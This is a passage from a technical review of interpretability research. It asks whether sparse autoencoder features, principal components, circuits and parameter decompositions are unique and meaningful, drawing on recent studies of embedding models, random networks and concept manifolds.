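Real SAEs probably have fewer atoms than the network has features, and they fit only approximately. Peng and colleagues address this case with their recovery principle, which states that an SAE with too few atoms learns the most frequent true atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which true atom i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most frequent. If the SAE may use K atoms per input and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers the direction and activity of every atom with

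pᵢ ≥ C T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M.

A dictionary of m atoms could keep the m most frequent true atoms and ignore the rest, with an error of at most K T(m). A good SAE must therefore have an error of about that size or less. If it lacked an atom much more frequent than T(m), it would make errors on too many inputs. The theorem requires that exactly K atoms are active on every input, that no atom always accompanies another, and that the amounts by which atoms are active are spread fairly evenly over their range.

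If the frequency of the i-th atom falls as 1/i², the guarantee covers only a number of atoms proportional to √m, which is 64 for m = 4,096 before we include the constant C. For K = 32, the published proof gives a C above 10²⁹⁰⁰, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a real SAE. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and their SAEs did far better on artificial data. The theory predicts that some features will persist in larger dictionaries, but not how many.

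### Tests on two embedding models

An embedding model converts a text into a single vector, which a search engine, for example, can use to find similar texts. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each of two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms and increased K from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

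They counted an atom as persistent if one-to-one matching gave it a partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. At 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of the Gemini atoms and 69.4% of the Nemotron atoms were persistent. Comparing activity instead of direction, with a correlation of at least 0.7, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. These are the Gemini results by direction at three sizes, with a second run of the same size for comparison:

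| Atoms | K | Matched in a second run | Larger SAEs compared | Persistent in all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 8 | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 5 | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 2 | 48.5% |

At 32,768 atoms, persistence is only slightly below agreement between seeds, so most of the unmatched atoms would probably also have lacked a match in a second run of the same size. The gap is much wider at 512 atoms, where at least 32% of atoms reappeared in a second run of the same size but not in every larger SAE, so a feature can be reproducible at one size and still depend on that size.

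The number of persistent atoms rose from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as expected if larger SAEs keep the frequent features and add rarer ones. In the SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 atoms, a persistent atom was active more often than a non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of comparisons.

Atoms can persist across dictionary sizes without matching the true factors. For example, the first 512 principal components are the same however many the analyst keeps, but they are usually blends of the true factors. Peng and colleagues therefore also changed the training data. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five selections of texts, and between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched between any two SAEs. For principal components, the share was at most 15%, and the median was 1%.

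The comparison favours the SAEs, but it does not isolate the effect of changing the data. Eight of the ten pairs of selections share texts, and one selection contains all the others. Only two pairs share no texts, such as the data sets built from Wikipedia and those that are not. A second run on the same texts, which Peng and colleagues do not report at this size, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the seed.

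The artificial data, which had 4,096 true features in 512 dimensions with eight active at a time, provide a benchmark for the size test. When K was also eight, about 94% to 96% of the atoms had a partner with similar activity in every larger SAE, at a stricter threshold of 0.8. The embedding models' figures were much lower, at 60% and 66%. Either the embedding vectors depart from the postulate or the SAEs had the wrong K, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

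### Parents that disappear and return

The theory also predicts that a large enough SAE recovers both a broad feature and its narrower ones. Peng and colleagues prove this for families in which a parent is always active with exactly one of its two children. Their proof guarantees recovery of when each feature is active but not of its direction, because subtracting some of the parent's direction from a child's and raising the parent's activation to compensate leaves the fit unchanged.

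They tested the prediction on the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each category, they found the atom whose activity best identified its members. On average, identification was best in one of the two largest SAEs at every level of all three hierarchies.

Some parents disappeared at intermediate sizes. This table shows how often the best Gemini atom for "begins with a" was active on words with four particular beginnings:

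| Atoms | K | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 atoms had separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as", each containing some of the direction for "a". Peng and colleagues compare such mixtures to molecules. If an SAE has only one atom for a family, it learns an average of the family's members. If it has a few, it learns one atom per child, each mixing that child with the parent, and no atom is active on the whole family. With enough atoms, it can learn the parent and the children separately.

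The parent may have come back because K had also risen from 32 to 128, rather than because the dictionary was larger. When Peng and colleagues set K to 128 in the smaller SAEs, the parent no longer disappeared. They conclude that too small a K may be the main cause of splitting.

Their simplest example shows that adding atoms is not enough to separate features. A "pet" feature always occurs with either "cat" or "dog", in equal amounts. Two atoms, "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", already reconstruct both animals exactly, so a third cannot reduce the error. Separate atoms have an advantage only if the amount of "pet" varies independently of the amounts of "cat" and "dog".

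### Where the two accounts disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because Leask and colleagues ask how many atoms of the larger SAE are new, while Peng and colleagues ask how many atoms of the smaller one survive. Even if all 4,096 atoms of a small SAE survived in one with 131,072, they would make up only 3% of the larger dictionary. New atoms in a larger SAE are therefore compatible with the recovery principle, which also implies that small dictionaries are incomplete. The two groups do disagree about whether the atoms of a large SAE are atomic.

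Whether an SAE learns atoms that combine features depends partly on how it enforces sparsity. Under an L1 penalty, using two atoms usually incurs a larger penalty than using one that combines them, so learning combinations lowers the penalty whenever the dictionary has room for them. A TopK SAE can use K atoms without an added penalty. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the dictionary grew 128-fold while the number of active atoms rose by only a quarter, so the Einstein atom may be a mixture of the kind that Peng and colleagues expect when too few atoms are active. They suggest that Anthropic's large L1 SAEs have the same problem and that the penalty is too strong. But Dorrell's result implies that a weaker L1 penalty would not prevent splitting in a sufficiently wide dictionary.

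Nobody knows the right value for a fixed K. If K is too large, many dictionaries may fit equally well. When Peng and colleagues raised K to 128 in the 4,096-atom Gemini SAE and left the larger SAEs unchanged, persistence fell from 72.6% to 58.7%. The recovery principle also assumes that each text contains exactly K concepts, but the number varies.

The activations also differ. An embedding summarises a whole text, while GPT-2's residual stream has a separate vector for each token. Peng and colleagues call residual streams the natural next test, so their figure of 70% is not direct evidence about the layers in which Leask and colleagues found combinations.

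A threshold of 0.7 also can't reliably separate a surviving feature from one that has split. An equal mixture of two orthogonal atoms has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so "pet and cat" would count as a match for "pet". The activity test has a similar weakness. If a rare parent splits into two children, each active on half of the parent's examples and always at the same strength, each child's activity has a correlation of about 0.707 with the parent's. With three equal children, the correlation would be 0.58, below the threshold.

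The unmatched atoms also fit both interpretations, since they could be mixtures that a larger dictionary will separate or evidence that each dictionary size divides the activations differently. At 32,768 atoms, they make up about half of the Gemini dictionary and 61% of the Nemotron one.

### An experiment that would separate them

A decisive test would vary dictionary size, K and the penalty independently on one layer of a language model. Researchers could train TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 at the sizes Leask and colleagues used and at larger ones, with a small and a large K at each size, and train L1 SAEs with matching numbers of active atoms. Each setting would need several seeds. For each dictionary, they would measure whether parent features such as "begins with a" are active whenever their children are, and whether a meta-SAE can still decompose the atoms. Matching atoms between sizes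 would require a cosine of about 0.9, so that equal mixtures of atoms no longer count as matches.

If Peng and colleagues are right, the TopK SAEs with a large K should keep their parents as they grow, and their atoms should become harder to decompose. The L1 SAEs should go on splitting, as Dorrell's limit suggests. If the largest TopK SAEs still consisted mostly of combinations, that would support the view that no size gives canonical units. A large TopK SAE with a small K would show whether extra atoms can bring back a lost parent without increasing K. Peng and colleagues would have to say in advance what size and K should be enough, because otherwise they could attribute any remaining mixture to a dictionary that was still too small.

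## Whether a unique decomposition would be meaningful to people

Even if every SAE learned the same atoms, regardless of seed and size, people might not understand those atoms and the network might not use them. A decomposition can have four properties, none of which guarantees the others: it is unique, it recovers the parts that generated the data, the network's output depends on its parts, and people can say accurately what each part stands for. For example, a network that detects French may also carry information about whether a text is a contract, even though no later layer uses that information. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the presence of a feature in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A classifier that detects contracts from the activations supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, while a claim near the top requires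 changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

### Unique components that mix concepts

Principal components can be unique without matching any single concept. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 if a text is French and 0 if it is English, and the second is 1 for a contract and 0 for a recipe. In a collection of 100 texts, French texts are more often contracts than English ones are:

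| | Texts | Activation | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French contract | 30 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| French recipe | 20 | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| English contract | 20 | (0, 1) | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| English recipe | 30 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Both coordinates have a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.05. The principal components therefore lie at 45 degrees to the coordinate axes, with variances of 0.30 and 0.20. Since these variances differ, PCA determines the components up to sign.

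Component 1 has the same value for a French recipe and an English contract, while component 2 has the same value for a French contract and an English recipe. A reader has to combine the two components to tell whether a text is French. Each of the original coordinates represents a single concept, but PCA cannot return them because those coordinates are correlated.

### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

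People can also find plausible explanations for atoms that reflect nothing the network has learned. Researchers usually generate explanations by giving a language model passages on which an atom is active and having it describe what the passages have in common. To score an explanation, they give it to a language model along with passages in which some tokens are marked, and the model judges whether the atom was active on the marked tokens.

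Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
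- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs.

For each SAE, they scored the explanations of 100 randomly chosen atoms. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. Bricken and colleagues had also found that they could use such scores to distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, so the problem appears to grow with model size.

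Random networks can produce such atoms because a given token always enters the network as the same vector. If the inputs have sparse codes, multiplying them by a random matrix changes the atoms but not the codes, as in the experiment with compressed photographs. An atom that was active only on "trainers" therefore stays active only on "trainers". Heap and colleagues found such an atom in layer 12 of an untrained model. Nonlinear layers may also create sparse structure. In a test with artificial data, the outputs of a small random network were almost as easy to encode sparsely when its inputs were Gaussian noise as when they were sparse combinations of features. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

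Plausible explanations can also be wrong. One atom in a random network responded to "Stark" in phrases such as "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but was explained as representing individuals or entities with authority over something.

The trained and random networks differed in ways that the average score did not show. In the trained models, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while atoms in the random models mostly responded to only one or a few. Only the trained models had atoms that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. Other tests distinguish trained from random networks better. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, found few stable atoms in a random GPT-2. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure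 from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

A later study by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE instead. One version has fixed random atoms and learns only the encoder. Another has a fixed random encoder and learns the atoms and the activity thresholds. A third lets each atom move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting direction. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 atoms:

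| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with a random part |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The atoms with limited movement could not have come close to most true features. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so if the starting directions are uniformly random, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it. Moving that atom as far as the rule allows, about 37 degrees, raises the similarity to at most 0.67, which is below even the lenient threshold of 0.7 that most studies use for a match.

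These results show that the tests are weak, but not that the trained atoms are meaningless. Each version still learns part of the SAE. When only the atoms are random, for instance, the encoder can learn to activate each one on a coherent set of inputs, and the explanations describe those inputs. An accurate explanation of when an atom is active is therefore weak evidence that its direction is right.

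### Concepts without preferred axes

Some concepts may take up several dimensions without any natural axes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for related words and found smooth shapes, which they call manifolds. The days of the week form a ring, and colours lie on a curved surface with hue running around it.

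Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular atoms can represent every day exactly if codes may be negative, and so can any rotation of them. An L1 penalty barely distinguishes between these rotations, because the absolute values in the seven codes always add up to between 8.88 and 8.93. The sum is lowest when one atom points along a day, so seven pairs of atoms tie for the minimum, one for each day. No criterion that depends only on lengths and angles can break this tie, because moving every day one place around the circle leaves the data the same but turns each of these pairs into another.

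With seven atoms, an SAE can give each day its own. The codes then add up to 7, the lowest possible total, so an L1 penalty selects this dictionary over any pair of atoms. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports more generally that the standard SAE objective is lower with extra directions within a concept's subspace than with a basis alone. The seven atoms are unique and easy to label. But someone who examines the "Wednesday" atom alone would not learn that Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday, because the order of the days appears only in the angles between atoms.

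In a real language model, the atoms divide concepts less neatly. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama and found that reconstructing each concept took many more atoms than the number of dimensions it occupied. For years, some atoms were active only on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Several atoms often covered overlapping parts of the same shape.

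Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the group of atoms is the meaningful unit. They suggest that different runs may divide the same shape in different but equally valid ways, which would agree with the reproducible subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues report. They also show that the shapes affect the model's behaviour. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. Adding a single atom can have a less meaningful effect. In the idealised ring, adding the "Thursday" atom to the activation for Wednesday gives a vector that corresponds to no day, because it points halfway between the two and is 1.8 times as long as either.

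Treating subspaces as the unit enlarges the list of trivial ambiguities, because the matrix Q may then mix atoms freely within a group, but not between groups. The analyst still has to find the groups, and Bhalla and colleagues do this by looking for atoms that are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered groups for colour, temperature and political bias, and revealed one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping atoms by the similarity of their directions did not work. But Bhalla and colleagues describe their method as a workaround, because many atoms respond to several concepts. The data also cannot separate groups that always occur together, just as they cannot separate atoms that always occur together.

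A plane can also have meaningful axes even if its points form a ring. If weekends lay further from the centre than weekdays, for example, an axis from weekdays to weekends would be easy to understand, and rotating the axes would obscure it. Researchers therefore need to check each subspace for such differences before concluding that its axes are arbitrary.

### What interventions can decide

An intervention changes part of an activation and measures the effect on the output. It can show that the network doesn't use that part, even if the part is unique and easy to understand. Suppose a later layer of the network with French and English texts outputs only the first coordinate. Changing the "contract" coordinate would then have no effect, showing that this output does not depend on it.

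The principal components predict the results of interventions just as well. Increasing either component by 1 changes the output by 0.71, which is enough to predict the effect of any change to the activation. More generally, when later layers depend linearly on the activations, every basis of the same space gives the same predictions, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel as before. If we also require that as few parts as possible affect each output, the original coordinates are better, because only one of them affects the detection of French. But if another network computed the sum and the difference of the two coordinates, the principal components would be better by the same rule. The simplest parts for explaining a network's computation may therefore be blends that people find unnatural.

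A nonlinearity can rule out some of these alternatives, as ReLU does for the axes of a layer, but many explanations may still pass the same causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute even this simple function. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that both are not, or it could check whether each input is true without the other and combine the results.

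Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways. They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and then listed all the ways to interpret their units as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could carry out their steps. To test a place, they replaced its activity on one input with its activity on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. These are the numbers that passed perfectly in this one network:

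| | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 |
| Placements of the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had at least one perfect placement. The swaps therefore could not show which of them the network used.

As the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, although the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates.

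In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits. We can't infer from this how many circuits a language model contains. Two circuits also counted as different even if they differed by only one unit, so some of the alternatives may be very similar. But choosing the smallest circuit still didn't leave a single explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

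Stricter causal tests might remove more of the ties. A circuit test shows only that a set of units is sufficient, and a different set may be sufficient too. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. Testing this would also require intervening on the components outside the circuit. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with a random part did as well on the causal test as fully trained ones, so that test was evidently not strict enough.

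### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components. Braun et al. and Bushnaq et al. proposed methods of this kind in 2025. Each component is meant to be a part of the network's computation. For example, the layer that detects French has no weights that act on "contract", so "contract" cannot become a component of that layer.

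Requiring the components to add up to the original weights is not enough to determine them. Suppose a layer copies two coordinates unchanged, so that its weight matrix is the identity matrix I. For any two perpendicular vectors u and v of length 1,

I = uuᵀ + vvᵀ.

Every rotation of u and v therefore gives another valid pair of components. The analyst can narrow the choice by preferring the pair that requires the fewest components on each input. This applies the sparsity criterion to computation instead of codes, and it also favours the coordinates if every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1).

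The criterion has similar limits. If the layer copies the ring of days, the best pairs of components need one component for one day and both for the other six. Seven pairs tie, as they did under the L1 penalty. The analyst could avoid choosing between them by treating the whole plane as one component.

When a network always needs two components together, the data cannot determine how to divide the weights between them. The same problem arises with atoms that always occur together. A preference for simple components may select one division, but the analyst then has to justify that preference.

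It can be unclear whether a network needs a particular component to process an input. If two components do the same job, deleting either one changes nothing, while deleting both breaks the computation. An analyst who tests each deletion separately might call both components unnecessary, while one who has already deleted the first might call the second necessary. Even if a method settles such questions, people may still find it hard to describe a component that the network uses on many unrelated inputs.

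### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Those who require a unique explanation can argue, as Nelson and colleagues do, that two different mechanisms cannot both be correct. Méloux and colleagues add that people prefer explanations that fit their observations into one coherent account, and that incompatible explanations leave them feeling that they have not understood.

Two accounts that pass the same tests may also make different predictions about untested cases, where an explanation would be most useful. Suppose a network has two circuits that can each produce an unwanted behaviour. An engineer who knows about only one might delete it and wrongly expect the behaviour to stop.

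On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to serve its purpose, such as predicting or controlling behaviour. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. In interpretability research, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanations from their method still allowed people to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of an explanation resolves this dispute. They also warn that identifiability may require constraints too strong to be realistic.

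The pragmatic position is most convincing when one account can be translated into the other. Two bases for the same linear readout imply the same result for every possible intervention, so the choice between them doesn't affect prediction or control. Philosophers who defend using several explanations often mean compatible ones, such as accounts of the same system at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues instead found conflicting explanations of the same behaviour at the same level, which differ in the algorithm or its location.

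Further experiments could settle some of these disagreements. To test an account in which a behaviour depends entirely on one circuit, researchers can delete that circuit and see whether the behaviour stops. If it continues, they can look for a second circuit and include both in the explanation. Where no experiment distinguishes the remaining accounts, researchers can still report what those accounts have in common. In the ring of days, for example, every pair of axes gives the same order of days and the same distances between them.
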